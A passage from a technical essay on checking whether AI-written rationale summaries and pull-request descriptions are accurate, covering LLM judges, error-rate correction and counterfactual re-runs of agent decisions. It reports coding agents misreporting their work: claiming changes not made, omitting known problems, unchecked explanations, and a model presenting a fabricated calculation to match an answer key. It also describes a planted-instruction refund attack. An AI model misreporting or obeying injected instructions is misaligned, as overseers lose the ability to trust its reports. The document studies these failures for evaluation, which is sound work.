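Precision also depends on how finely the text is split into claims. If claims 10 and 11 were a single claim, the same summary would have eight supported claims out of 11, or 0.73. Models also differ in how finely they split text. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o extracted an average of 22 claims per article, while five other models extracted 14 to 16. A comparison between summarisers should therefore use the same splitter for all of them.

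### Evidence for the "because"

The record in this example contains both the complaints and the search for a smaller model. A checker that looked up only these two facts would approve a sentence that joined them with "because", even though nobody on the team made that connection. The cause therefore has its own row in the table.

The best evidence for a causal claim is a statement made at the time that one thing led to the other, like the review comment behind claim 3. The order of events can also help. If a configuration check rejects 500 steps and the agent's next action is to enter 2,000, the transcript shows that the change followed the rejection and makes it likely that the rejection caused it. The summary should make clear whether it is reporting the sequence or the cause. Order is better at ruling causes out. If the complaints had arrived a week after the team started looking for a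 smaller model, that would contradict claim 11, not just leave it unconfirmed.

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) builds a benchmark from errors of this type. GPT-4o-mini rewrote summaries of television episodes and books so that the individual claims are correct but the overall story is false. Automatic fact-checkers are poorly equipped to catch such errors. *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy, 2025) reports that false links between cause and effect are a common reason to reject a claim, but that current methods have no dedicated causal reasoning. The paper's system extracts the relations between events from the claim and the evidence, then applies rules to find conflicts.

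When the record supports a summary's "because", that confirms only that someone recorded that reason, which may not be the real one. The reviewer who wrote that the 7B model wouldn't fit may simply have preferred the 3B model.

### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts and classifies the first as implying the second (supported), contradicting it (contradicted) or doing neither (not found). Many of these models can process only a short text at a time, so a program first has to pick the passages for them.

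*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) describes a typical way to check a summary against its source. A program converts every sentence in both texts into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each summary sentence, it retrieves the most similar source sentences, each with its neighbours. The checker scores the summary sentence against each snippet separately and keeps the highest score.

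Keeping only the highest snippet score is risky for design discussions. If a developer proposes a fix and later withdraws it, the proposal fully supports the claim that the team planned the fix, and the withdrawal doesn't lower the score. A claim that depends on two distant passages may also fail, because no single snippet contains both.

Mujahid and colleagues used this method to test six popular checkers on science fiction stories, human-rights judgments and computer-science papers. They had GPT-4o edit the summaries in seven ways that shouldn't affect accuracy, such as replacing words with synonyms or rephrasing a statement as an equivalent negative. A reliable checker would give the same score before and after, but all six changed their scores to some extent. MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model that can read about 32,000 tokens at once, was among the steadiest but did poorly on the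 negatives, especially in the legal texts. Including more of the text around each retrieved sentence helped in only some domains.

The checkers were also less reliable on claims that resembled many parts of the source. This is a problem for rationale summaries, because a claim like "to make training more stable" resembles many entries in a training log.

The study measured consistency, though, so a checker that gave every summary the same score would have passed perfectly. *Fast and Faithful* (2026) includes a test set for whether checkers find errors in long documents. It has 337 samples averaging about 17,500 tokens, and half of them contain planted errors. The longest document in RAGTruth, a standard benchmark for this task, has only 2,632 tokens. An agent's session transcript can be far longer than either.

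### LLM judges and cited sources

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that receives a claim, evidence and grading instructions. It can combine several passages and explain its verdict, which makes it more flexible than an entailment model. If the summary cites its sources, the judge can start from the cited passage instead of searching for one.

A cited source has to exist, be about the right subject and support the claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text that calls the Taylor series a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook. The link works and the book covers Taylor series, but it defines them as infinite sums. The summariser Argus made the same kind of mistake when it labelled an option "an alternative" even though the team had chosen it. Its evidence came from the right discussion but didn't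 support the label.

Leung and colleagues tested eight judges on 624 pairs of claims and sources. They had planted errors in about 60% of the claims, and only 18.4% of the pairs passed the test of whether the source supported the claim. The judges' F1 scores on that test ranged from 0.649 to 0.750, and their margins of error overlapped so much that none was clearly best. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest but cost about 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest judge, GPT-OSS-120B.

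Among judges with similar F1 scores, some accepted more bad citations and others rejected more good ones. Accepting bad citations is the more serious error for a team trying to catch invented reasons, so the team should look at the two error rates separately. Six models proposed the reference labels, and a person then reviewed them. When the models disagreed about whether a citation supported a claim, each model matched the person's final label in only 43% to 67% of cases. It therefore makes sense to run two or three judges and have a person review the cases where they disagree.

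Judges are worse at noticing what is missing. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested three judges on chains of thought with altered or deleted steps. They detected 83% to 95% of the altered steps, although DeepSeek-V3.1, which detected the most, also raised false alarms on 29.6% of the unaltered chains. Even when 70% of the steps were deleted, the judges' coverage scores correlated at most 0.331 with the true coverage. Listing the reasons and checking the summary for each one is therefore better than asking a judge whether the summary is complete.

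### Can models tell when a commit message is wrong?

Commit messages make a good test because each one belongs to a known code change. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested six openly available models on 52,127 pairs of messages and code changes, of which 19,967 didn't match. Claude Sonnet 4 created the mismatches by altering real messages in one of seven ways, for example by naming the wrong file, swapping "add" for "remove" or changing the stated purpose. Each model judged five times whether each pair matched, and the majority verdict counted.

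On average, the models caught 63.8% of the mismatches and wrongly flagged about 14% of the matching messages. The paper's abstract reports that they caught 85.95% of the mismatches, but the labels for mismatched and matching messages seem to be swapped there. The detection rates for the seven types of mismatch imply that DeepSeek-V3.1 caught 73.05% of mismatches overall, which is exactly the figure the paper lists as that model's success rate on *matching* messages.

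Wrong purposes were the hardest to detect. The six models caught an average of 47% of them, compared with 73% of wrong file names. Kimi-K2 caught the most wrong purposes, at 67%. Prompting it to reason step by step raised this to 82%, but raised its false alarm rate on matching messages from 17% to 22%.

One of the changes removed a line of debugging code from the Apache Doris database. The altered message claimed that this would improve monitoring, but the developers had removed the line to fix a bug. The most accurate model overall, gpt-oss-20B, approved the message with every prompt the researchers tried. It correctly observed that the line was gone, but it also accepted the false explanation for removing it. The real reason wasn't in the code change, so the model had little chance of finding it.

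Real mismatches are probably even harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues kept an altered message only if Claude Sonnet 4 could write a description of the code change that agreed with the original message but not the altered one. This filter removed many cases in which the code gives no clue to the change's purpose, which are the cases where a reader most needs a rationale.

Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found much more encouraging results in *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models*. Six experienced developers rated messages for 400 Python and Java commits from 0 to 4 on how well they described what had changed and, separately, how well they explained why. With the best prompt, GPT-4's ratings correlated with the developers' at 0.65 for "what" and 0.78 for "why", about as closely as the developers agreed with each other. No text-similarity score correlated with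 the developers' "why" ratings above 0.20.

The two studies measured different things, so their results don't really conflict. GPT-4 rated how well a message explained the reason for a code change, and it saw only the message and the change. It could do well by detecting whether a message gave a reason at all, and many apparently didn't, since the developers' own messages averaged only 1.42 on "why". *CodeFuse-CommitEval* tested whether models could tell if the stated reason was right, which was much harder for them. A high "why" score from a judge is therefore evidence that an explanation is plausible, but only weak evidence that it matches the record.

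GPT-4's ratings also varied when Zeng and colleagues repeated identical requests. About a quarter of the pairs of ratings differed, and 8% of the pairs on "why" differed by more than one point. The researchers recommend averaging several runs and giving little weight to small differences.

### Where judges go wrong

A judge may reward fluent writing. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase 342 of the developers' messages without changing their meaning, and three of the four judges rated the new versions higher on both questions. The differences were at most 0.11 points on the scale from 0 to 4, so the bias is mild, but it could favor invented reasons, which are often the most fluent sentences in a summary. It helps to give the judge one claim at a time, without the surrounding prose, and to require a quotation that a program can look up in the record.

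**Judges from the summariser's own family.** There is limited evidence that a judge favours its own model family. GPT-4 rated its own rephrasings 0.08 points higher than the originals, but Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 gave them a similar increase, which suggests that style raised the scores, not family. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that Gemma 4 was much worse at grading biology answers from Gemma 3 than from Qwen 2.5. But Mistral Large showed nearly the same gap, so Gemma 3's answers may have been harder to grade.

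A bigger concern is that models from different families miss many of the same errors. All six models in *CodeFuse-CommitEval* missed the same 1,272 mismatches. If their errors had been independent, they would all have missed only about 19. Some mismatches are harder for every model, which explains at least part of the gap. Using a judge from another family is an easy precaution, but its agreement with the first model is not independent confirmation.

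A judge given only the pull request will mark "to prevent loss spikes" as supported and miss the failed check in the transcript. Missing context also causes false alarms. In another case from Zhang and colleagues, Kimi-K2 flagged a correct part of a message because the code that confirmed it was a few lines outside the extract. Like "no reason recorded", a "not found" result should come with a list of the documents searched, and a person should search the rest of the record before deleting the claim.

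**Vague claims.** "To improve performance" could refer to speed, memory or accuracy, so almost any record contains something that fits. Human checkers found that a few of the altered messages in *CodeFuse-CommitEval* were still correct, because saying that code was "added" or "removed" can mean much the same as saying it was "updated". A summariser could raise its precision by writing only vague claims. One remedy is a fourth verdict, "too vague to check", which counts against precision just as "not found" does.

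### Correcting a measured error rate

Suppose a team has a judge check 1,000 claims from its rationale summaries, and the judge flags 12% as unsupported. (Here that includes both contradicted claims and those not found.) The true rate is probably different because the judge makes two kinds of error. Its *sensitivity* is the share of unsupported claims that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of supported claims that it passes. The flagged claims are a mixture of real problems and false alarms:

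flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the true rate of unsupported claims is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 9.3%, which is about 93 of the 1,000 claims. The judge catches 75 of them, misses the other 18 or 19, and wrongly flags about 45 supported claims. More than a third of its flags are wrong, even though it passes 95% of supported claims, because supported claims far outnumber unsupported ones.

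This judge flags too many claims overall when fewer than 20% are unsupported, and too few when more than 20% are. If a team improves its summariser so that the true rate of unsupported claims falls from 40% to 10%, the flagged rate falls only from 35% to 12.5%.

The corrected figure looks more exact than it is, because sensitivity and specificity are estimated from claims that people have checked. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a confidence interval that accounts for this. If the team measured sensitivity on 100 unsupported claims and specificity on 100 supported ones, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 2% to 15%. Most of the uncertainty comes from specificity. If the team instead divided the 200 labels as the paper advises, with about 160 supported claims and 40 unsupported ones, the interval would narrow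 to about 4% to 14%.

The correction is unreliable when the judge is poor. If sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, the formula divides by a number close to zero, so small errors in the estimates become large errors in the result. When Mistral Large judged biology answers, the denominator was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for those from Gemma 3. Fiedler shows that using one set of error rates for both models can make the better model appear worse with high confidence. A team that compares two summarisers should measure the judge's errors separately on each.

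### How many claims to check by hand

When a summary explains a single important decision, a person should check every claim in it. Checking a dozen claims with links to their sources won't take long, and she can't determine from an error rate whether this particular summary is right.

For a large batch, about 200 hand-checked claims is a reasonable start. But if they are chosen at random and only 9% are unsupported, the sample will contain about 18 unsupported claims, too few to measure how well the judge detects them. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports an example of this problem, in which GPT-5 agreed with human annotators on 122 of 130 items, or 93.8%. The annotators had answered "yes" on 122 items, so a program that always answered "yes" would have agreed with them equally often. GPT-5 agreed with them on only one of the other eight.

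It's better to sample separately from the claims the judge flagged and the claims it passed. In the batch of 1,000, a person could check 100 of the 120 flagged claims and 100 of the 880 passed ones, choosing at random within each group. Suppose she finds that 62 of the flagged claims and two of the passed ones are unsupported. Weighting each group by its share of the batch gives 0.12 × 0.62 + 0.88 × 0.02, or about 9.2%, with a margin of roughly three points either way. The margin would be about four points for a simple random sample of 200, and five or six for the correction formula with 200 labels. The formula is mainly useful for later batches, when the team wants to reuse its labels and has reason to think the judge's error rates haven't changed.

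If the team has several summarisers or types of claim, it should sample from each. Claims about causes should be their own group, since models are much worse at checking purposes than file names. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) is a good example to follow. It balanced its sample by language, model and the judge's initial score, and hid the score and the model's name from the labellers. It used 540 examples to adjust the judge's prompt and a separate 108 to test the final version. A judge tested on the same examples used to adjust its prompt will look better than it is, because the prompt has been fitted to those answers.

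Even if a person checks 100 claims about causes and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 4%, or one wrong claim in every 27.

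## How often coding agents misdescribe their own work

If a coding agent misdescribes its own work in a pull request, a summary can pass a check against that pull request and still be wrong. Measured rates of such misdescription range from under 0.01% to about 65%, largely because researchers and AI companies count different things.

### A program written entirely by Claude

In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) examined the history of Extractor, a Python program of about 21,000 lines that works out how Apple's software formats its data. Claude models wrote all the code, tests and commits over several weeks, in response to 678 instructions from a user. Leith had the 210 commits, the transcripts of 25 sessions and the notes Claude kept, so he could compare what Claude told the user with what had happened.

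GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, split Claude's responses into 9,967 statements. Leith kept the 6,818 in a concluding paragraph, bolded takeaway or summary table, since readers probably pay most attention to those. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 then each sorted these statements by type, and assigned the same type to about 90% of them.

Different types of statement need different evidence. One can check a fact or an explanation of how some code works by running or reading the code as it was when Claude made the statement. To check a diagnosis, one has to see whether a later fix aimed at the supposed cause made the problem go away. A script collected evidence for each statement. Claude Sonnet 5 then gave a verdict, gathering more evidence where needed, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave a second. The table shows the results for a sample of about 3,900 statements, in which Leith deliberately oversampled the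 rarer types.

| Type of statement | What it covers | Accurate, according to Claude Sonnet 5 | Accurate, according to GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | For example, how many tests passed | 94.3% | 94.4% |
| Mechanism | How existing code works | 91.1% | 89.5% |
| Root cause | Why something went wrong | 89.3% | 90.5% |
| Proposed fix | A code change and what became of it | 79.4% | 79.8% |

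The low figure for fixes is misleading because it counts proposals the user rejected as inaccurate, though the user may have rejected them because of cost or risk. Without those proposals, accuracy is 93.4% by Claude's verdicts and 92.2% by GPT-5.6 Sol's. The difference between mechanisms and root causes is also too small to mean much, since the two models rank them in opposite orders.

A human researcher checked 200 verdicts that had found a problem and 200 that hadn't, and agreed with 93% to 98% of them, depending on the type. The researcher's corrections would have changed Claude's figures by at most 0.6 percentage points. There was also no sign that Claude judged work by Claude models more leniently than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

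Claude once pointed a user to a file, /tmp/c72.txt, that had never existed because a tool outage had made every attempt to create it fail silently. When the user couldn't find the file, Claude explained that it was in Claude's own sandbox, an isolated workspace that the user's command line couldn't see. Twelve lines later, Claude ran the user's command inside that workspace and got the same error. It then suggested that the file had been wiped during a long wait, and worked around the problem without checking either explanation. Both explanations sound reasonable, and either could have ended up in a commit message as the reason for a workaround.

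In another case, Claude correctly reported which nine fields of the program's output had changed, but was wrong about which part of the program determined how the remaining classes were handled. Thirteen minutes later, while debugging, it identified the right part, and the commit message names that part. The commit message is the better source on what the code does, but the earlier report is better evidence of what Claude was assuming when it made the change.

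Small error rates per statement add up over a whole response. Claude judged that 23.0% of responses contained at least one wrong fact, mechanism or diagnosis, and GPT-5.6 Sol judged that 21.6% did. Counting errors in proposed fixes too raises both figures to 29.5%. The first two figures are probably too low, because they count errors only in the statements Leith sampled and leave out claims that the models could neither confirm nor refute.

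Extractor is a single project with an unusual purpose, so the rates may not carry over to other work. It's also relatively easy to check, because anyone can rerun a Python program in minutes, whereas testing a claim about why a training run went wrong might take weeks of computation.

### What the commits leave out

Leith also searched the transcripts for mistakes that Claude had fixed before committing. A program looked for a failed test followed by an edit and then a pass. The same pattern appears when Claude breaks code on purpose to see whether a test fails, so Claude Sonnet 5 read each episode to tell the two apart. A human checked every episode that the model classed as a mistake.

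Claude introduced a real error in 15 of the 105 rounds of coding that Leith could analyse (14.3%). None of these errors is visible in the commit history. Eight were in the tests and four were in the program. In the other three, Claude made a correct change but failed to update a test that depended on it.

Leith used the same transcripts to determine what had prompted each commit. For each one, he found the command that created it in the transcript, then gave the two models the instructions, responses and actions that led up to that command, along with any project documents the commit message cited, such as the to-do list. DRMiner and CoMRAT, by contrast, look for reasons in issues or commit messages.

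About a quarter of the commits were housekeeping, such as edits to the notes. Of the rest, 86% to 90% were proactive, most often because Claude had reviewed working code and found something to improve. The other 10% to 14% were reactions to a problem, such as a failed test or an external tool that rejected Extractor's output.

In the warm-up example, this method would have a good chance of finding the failed configuration check, which the pull request omits. But a trigger isn't a complete reason, and the models relied partly on what Claude had said during the session. Leith also doesn't report how often the commit messages and the transcripts gave different triggers. That comparison would come closer than any of his figures to measuring how often an agent records the wrong reason. He has published the dataset, so someone else could make the comparison.

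### Pull requests that claim changes nobody made

Most public work by agents comes without transcripts, but anyone can compare a pull request's description with its code. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, did this for 23,247 pull requests by five agents, all from GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. They used a formula to give each one a score between 0 and 1:

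score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope part of the score measures whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed. The file-type part measures whether the agent changed the kinds of files the description mentions, so a description that claims new tests loses points if no test file changed. The task-type part measures whether the wording fits the pull request's category, such as a bug fix. Gong and colleagues counted a score below 0.61 as high inconsistency, and 406 pull requests (1.7%) scored below that threshold.

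The formula doesn't account for the meaning of the code, so it misses many misaligned pull requests. Two of the researchers classified 600 pull requests by hand, and on these the formula had a precision of 0.742 and a recall of 0.548. Together with the other published results, these figures imply that 42 of the 600 were clearly misaligned. The formula flagged 23 of them and missed the other 19, and it also raised eight false alarms.

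Those 19 were 3.3% of the sampled pull requests that the formula passed. If it missed the same share in the full dataset, about 4.6% of all pull requests would be misaligned, not 1.7%. This is a rough estimate because the 600 weren't a simple random sample. Gong and colleagues also acknowledge that their choice of threshold weakens any claim about the absolute rate.

The researchers then sorted 432 partly or wholly misaligned pull requests by type. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed changes that weren't in the code. In another 22.0%, it left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it contained only placeholder or boilerplate text. Some of the claimed changes may have been unfinished work rather than false reports, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a pull request contains any code at all and to watch for phrases like "I'm starting to work on it".

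Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. People who summarise only accepted changes should encounter few such pull requests, because 115 of the 18,397 merged pull requests (0.6%) were highly inconsistent by this score.

Reviewers may reject pull requests with false descriptions without noticing that the descriptions are false, since they would reject an empty pull request whatever its description said. The results for individual agents fit this explanation. Most of GitHub Copilot's mismatches were claims of changes that didn't exist, and maintainers accepted 3.4% of its highly inconsistent pull requests, compared with 59.4% of its others. Cursor's most common problem was leaving changes out of its descriptions. Maintainers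 accepted 67.7% of its highly inconsistent pull requests and 73.3% of its others, a difference that could easily be chance. Cursor had only 31 highly inconsistent pull requests, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that reviewers are more likely to miss omissions than claims of nonexistent changes.

### Why descriptions look good on average

Two other studies used the same collection of pull requests and reached more favourable conclusions. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) measured how similar descriptions were to code changes in 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people. Agents scored slightly higher on all four measures. On the measure that uses the language model CodeBERT to compare meanings, agents averaged 0.936 and people 0.929.

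In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) had a model write a commit message from each code change, then compared it with the real message. Agents' messages were closer to the model's than people's were, with median similarities of 0.72 and 0.68. But agents' pull request descriptions matched their commit messages slightly less well (0.86) than people's did (0.88). Pham and Ghaleb conclude that agents describe individual commits well but struggle to combine them into an account of the whole change. The second comparison doesn't involve the code, so an agent that makes the same false claim in its commit message and its pull request description would get a high score.

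Neither study contradicts Gong and colleagues. If fewer than one description in 20 is badly wrong, those descriptions hardly change the average. Ogenrwot and Businge also studied only merged pull requests, which excludes many of the worst. Similarity is also a poor way to find errors. When Gong and colleagues tried a similar measure, it flagged 60% of all their pull requests as inconsistent, and only 8.3% of its flags in the hand-classified sample were correct. Pham and Ghaleb caution that their measures may not fully capture whether a description is true.

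### What the AI companies report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on how the company tested the model, describes a test that is close to writing a rationale summary. The test starts with the transcript of a coding session in which something went wrong, such as a test that still fails, a requested feature that is missing, or a design decision the agent made without approval. A user message then asks the model to summarise its work as a status report or a pull request description. The message doesn't ask about problems, and in some versions it congratulates the model on doing a great job.

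Opus 4.8 failed to mention the important problems in 3.7% of these transcripts, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier and generally more capable model. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, cites a later Anthropic card that gives rates of 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6 on what appears to be the same test. If those numbers are right, the failure rate varies widely between models, so teams should record which model wrote each account.

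The test may be easier than real work. Anthropic notes that the tested model didn't produce the transcripts itself, and that they are shorter than many real sessions in which models leave out problems.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) includes a category for false completion claims, defined as "claiming a task is complete, successful, or verified when it is not". Two models acting as investigators ran Opus 5 through about 3,200 simulated sessions based on about 1,600 scenarios, and Claude Mythos 5 scored its behaviour. Many of the scenarios were designed to provoke problems, so the scores are useful for comparing models but don't show how often Opus 5 makes such claims in ordinary use.

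The same card reports that in less than 0.01% of the Opus 5 outputs monitored inside the company, the answer was seriously misleading about the computation behind it. In the card's example, Opus 5 was answering a multiple-choice accounting question and calculated 3,300, which wasn't one of the options. It guessed which option the answer key would list and presented a calculation that ended in 3,600, leaving out a subtotal that would have exposed the discrepancy.

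This is one of the few published rates for how often a model misreports the way it reached an answer. The monitoring could catch this case because the model had written its plan in its chain of thought, so it may miss cases where the model doesn't. A separate review of training sessions found answers that described reasoning the model hadn't written down. For example, Opus 5 guessed "B" on a question about a folded cube because that seemed typical for such puzzles, then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent. The card gives no rate for such answers.

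Opus 5 flagged every flaw planted in a test of data analysis, but this doesn't show that it would flag the flaws that occur naturally in real datasets. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that seeing no failures in OpenAI's alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

### Why the rates differ

| Source | Unit | What counts as an error | Checker | Rate |
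|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leith | Single factual claim | The evidence contradicts it | Two models, with human samples | About 6% |
| Leith | Whole response | At least one wrong fact, mechanism or diagnosis | The same | 22% to 23% |
| Gong and colleagues | Pull request | The description clearly doesn't fit the code | A formula | 1.7% |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.8 | Summary of a session with known problems | It leaves out an important problem | Not specified | 3.7% |
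| Anthropic, Opus 5 | Monitored output | It misleads about the computation behind it | Automated monitoring | Under 0.01% |

Error rates can differ greatly just because one is measured per claim and another per response. If each claim independently has a 6% chance of being wrong, a response with four claims has about a 22% chance (1 − 0.94⁴) of containing an error.

These rates also depend on which sessions are counted. Anthropic's 3.7% is a share of sessions known to have gone wrong. If one real session in ten had such a problem, and the model omitted problems at the same rate, only 0.37% of all its summaries would omit one. That would be lower than Gong and colleagues' 1.7%, but someone relying on the summary of a failed session would still face a 3.7% chance that it omitted the problem.

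The studies' definitions also barely overlap. Leith checked statements that Claude made, so a response that didn't mention a failed test could pass as fully accurate. Anthropic's summary test focuses on such omissions. The checkers also miss different errors. The formula misses nearly half of the clearly misaligned descriptions, while Leith's models could run the code. Ranking the agents in one study against those in another would therefore be a mistake.

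Almost all of these figures concern what an agent did or how the software behaves, rather than why the agent chose one option over another. In the warm-up example, the pull request's "Prevents early loss spikes" is a short description of a small change to a configuration file, so it would probably pass Gong and colleagues' formula. Leith's method would check whether a longer warm-up prevents spikes, which may well be true. Anthropic's summary test might not penalise the agent for omitting the failed check, because the new value passed. The agent could do well on all three even if the reason it gave played no part in its decision.

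## Testing whether the stated reason drove the decision

To test whether a reason influenced an agent's decision, one can remove the reason and see whether the agent still decides the same way. This works because an agent, unlike a person, can face the same situation many times without remembering earlier attempts.

### How to re-run an agent's decision

A counterfactual re-run has six steps:

1. Define the decision precisely enough that anyone can tell whether it recurs.
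2. Restore the agent and its environment to a point before the decision.
3. Let the agent continue from there many times with nothing changed, and count how often it makes the same decision.
4. Remove or change the stated reason, leave everything else alone, and repeat the same number of runs.
5. Do the same for each rival reason.
6. For each reason, subtract the rate without it from the unaltered rate. The difference is the reason's effect, which should come with a confidence interval.

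The unaltered runs measure how often the agent makes the same decision when nothing is changed, which the original session alone can't establish. If it makes that decision only half the time, removing an irrelevant reason will seem to change the decision in half the runs. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) controls for this in a benchmark where models try to repair another agent's failed session by replacing one action. It compares each repair with a placebo, in which the agent repeats its original action and continues from there, and credits the repair only with the difference.

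Canale and Soulis also caution that a repair can work without correcting the original cause. Similarly, telling an agent to keep the warm-up at 500 steps might stop it from lengthening the warm-up, but wouldn't show why it did so before. To test a reason, the edit has to remove it without telling the agent what to decide.

The result also depends on where the re-run starts. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that reads a customer's message containing a planted instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it and then issues the refund. Restarting just before the last step is too late, because the agent has already decided. Shah suggests re-running from each step in turn to find the latest one at which a fresh decision still changes the outcome.

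Reading many transcripts is no substitute for re-runs. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) examined a benchmark of attacks on agents. In 84.9% of the sessions where an attack succeeded, the attack was hidden in an online service's response, not in a local file. But 84.6% of the test cases put the attack there, so the first figure doesn't show that agents are especially vulnerable to attacks from services. Similarly, loss spikes may come up in most sessions where an agent lengthens a warm-up simply because people mention them whenever they discuss warm-ups.

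### Re-running the warm-up decision

Suppose the team in the warm-up example restores the agent to the moment before it first tried to launch the training run. The decision recurs if the agent raises the warm-up above 500 steps. To remove the failed check, the team disables it, so that a run with 500 steps launches normally. To remove the worry about loss spikes, the team deletes a note about them from the repository and regenerates any sentence in the chain of thought that brings them up. Each condition gets 40 runs, with these invented results:

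| Condition | Runs with the longer warm-up | Rate | Effect of what was removed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 34 of 40 | 0.850 | | |
| Loss-spike worry removed | 33 of 40 | 0.825 | 0.03 ± 0.16 | −0.14 to 0.19 |
| Failed check removed | 5 of 40 | 0.125 | 0.73 ± 0.15 | 0.57 to 0.88 |

The margin comes from the standard approximation for the difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, each measured over n runs:

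margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

For the failed check, this is 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15/40 + 0.125 × 0.875/40), or 0.15.

The configuration check clearly had a large effect. The worry about loss spikes had no detectable effect, although the interval includes a drop of up to 19 percentage points. The pull request therefore poorly explains why the agent abandoned the 500-step warm-up. A summary could report this as "In re-runs, the agent lengthened the warm-up in 34 of 40 sessions with the configuration check and in 5 of 40 without it."

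These rates describe what the agent tends to do from that starting point, but the original session could have been an exception. If the check never discourages the agent from lengthening the warm-up, about 15% of the lengthenings (5 in 34) would have happened without the check. Preventing loss spikes may still be a good reason for a long warm-up, and whoever wrote the check may have had that reason in mind.

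They also don't explain why the agent chose 2,000 steps over 1,000, but the team can use the same runs to investigate. If the agent chose 2,000 in 30 of the 40 unaltered runs and in only 12 of the 40 without the loss-spike worry, the effect would be 0.45 ± 0.20. The check would then explain why the agent lengthened the warm-up, and the worry would help explain by how much. If the team thought of this question only after seeing the results, it should confirm the answer with new runs.

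### What exactly to remove

The agent wrote the pull request after the decision, so deleting a sentence from it can't affect the decision. The team has to find where the reason could have reached the agent earlier, such as the user's prompt, a file, a tool's output or the agent's own reasoning, and delete it there. The reason may also come from the model's training, where the team can't delete it. Most models probably know that a short warm-up can cause loss spikes, even without a note in the repository. The team could also change the reason, for example by adding a note that early spikes are harmless in this run. If neither deleting nor changing the reason affects the decision, that's better evidence that the reason didn't drive it than either result alone.

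Deleting the message about an event does not undo the event. If the team deleted the check's error message from the conversation but left the check running, the agent would hit the check again at the next launch. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that editing only the history measures the effect of what the agent sees while the environment stays the same. To measure the full effect of an event, testers have to restart from before it happened or change the history and the environment together.

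Edits can also change more than intended. Deleting a long discussion of loss spikes shortens the prompt and might remove the only mention of the number 2,000. One control is to replace an unrelated passage of the same length and see whether that changes the decision too. The source of a statement can matter as much as its content. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that moved the same wrong claims between a model's own reasoning and messages from users, tools or memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims changed by 23 to 93 percentage points.

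A clean edit is easiest when the stated reason is a single piece of evidence. *Bridge Evidence* (2026), a study of agents that search for information, describes deleting one of the ten documents in a search result, then replaying the agent from that step with the earlier log unchanged. A team could do the same with a benchmark result that supposedly persuaded an agent to choose a model.

### When two reasons are involved

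Removing reasons one at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose the user had also asked for a warm-up of at least 2,000 steps. The agent would then lengthen the warm-up without the check because of the request, and without the request because of the check. Both effects would be close to zero, though the two reasons together determined the decision. The solution is to run all four combinations. The table shows invented recurrence rates for reasons A and B:

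| Pattern | Both present | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Either is enough | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Both are needed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If both reasons are needed, removing either one lowers the rate by 0.8, so their effects add up to 1.6 even though removing both lowers it by only 0.8. Shah avoids this double counting with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. With two reasons, each one's share is the average of its effects with and without the other. Shah tested this on a simulated process that goes wrong only if two particular steps both fail. The method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to those steps and about zero to an irrelevant one, for a total close to the correct 0.91. Shah validated the method only on simulations of this kind, where the right answer was known.

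However, Shapley values may not show whether either reason is enough on its own or both are needed. In the table, A and B each get a share of 0.4 in both cases. An engineer considering deleting the check needs to know which case applies, so a summary should report all four rates. The number of combinations doubles with each added reason, reaching 1,024 for ten, so a team can only test the few most plausible reasons this way.

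### How many runs, and how exact a copy

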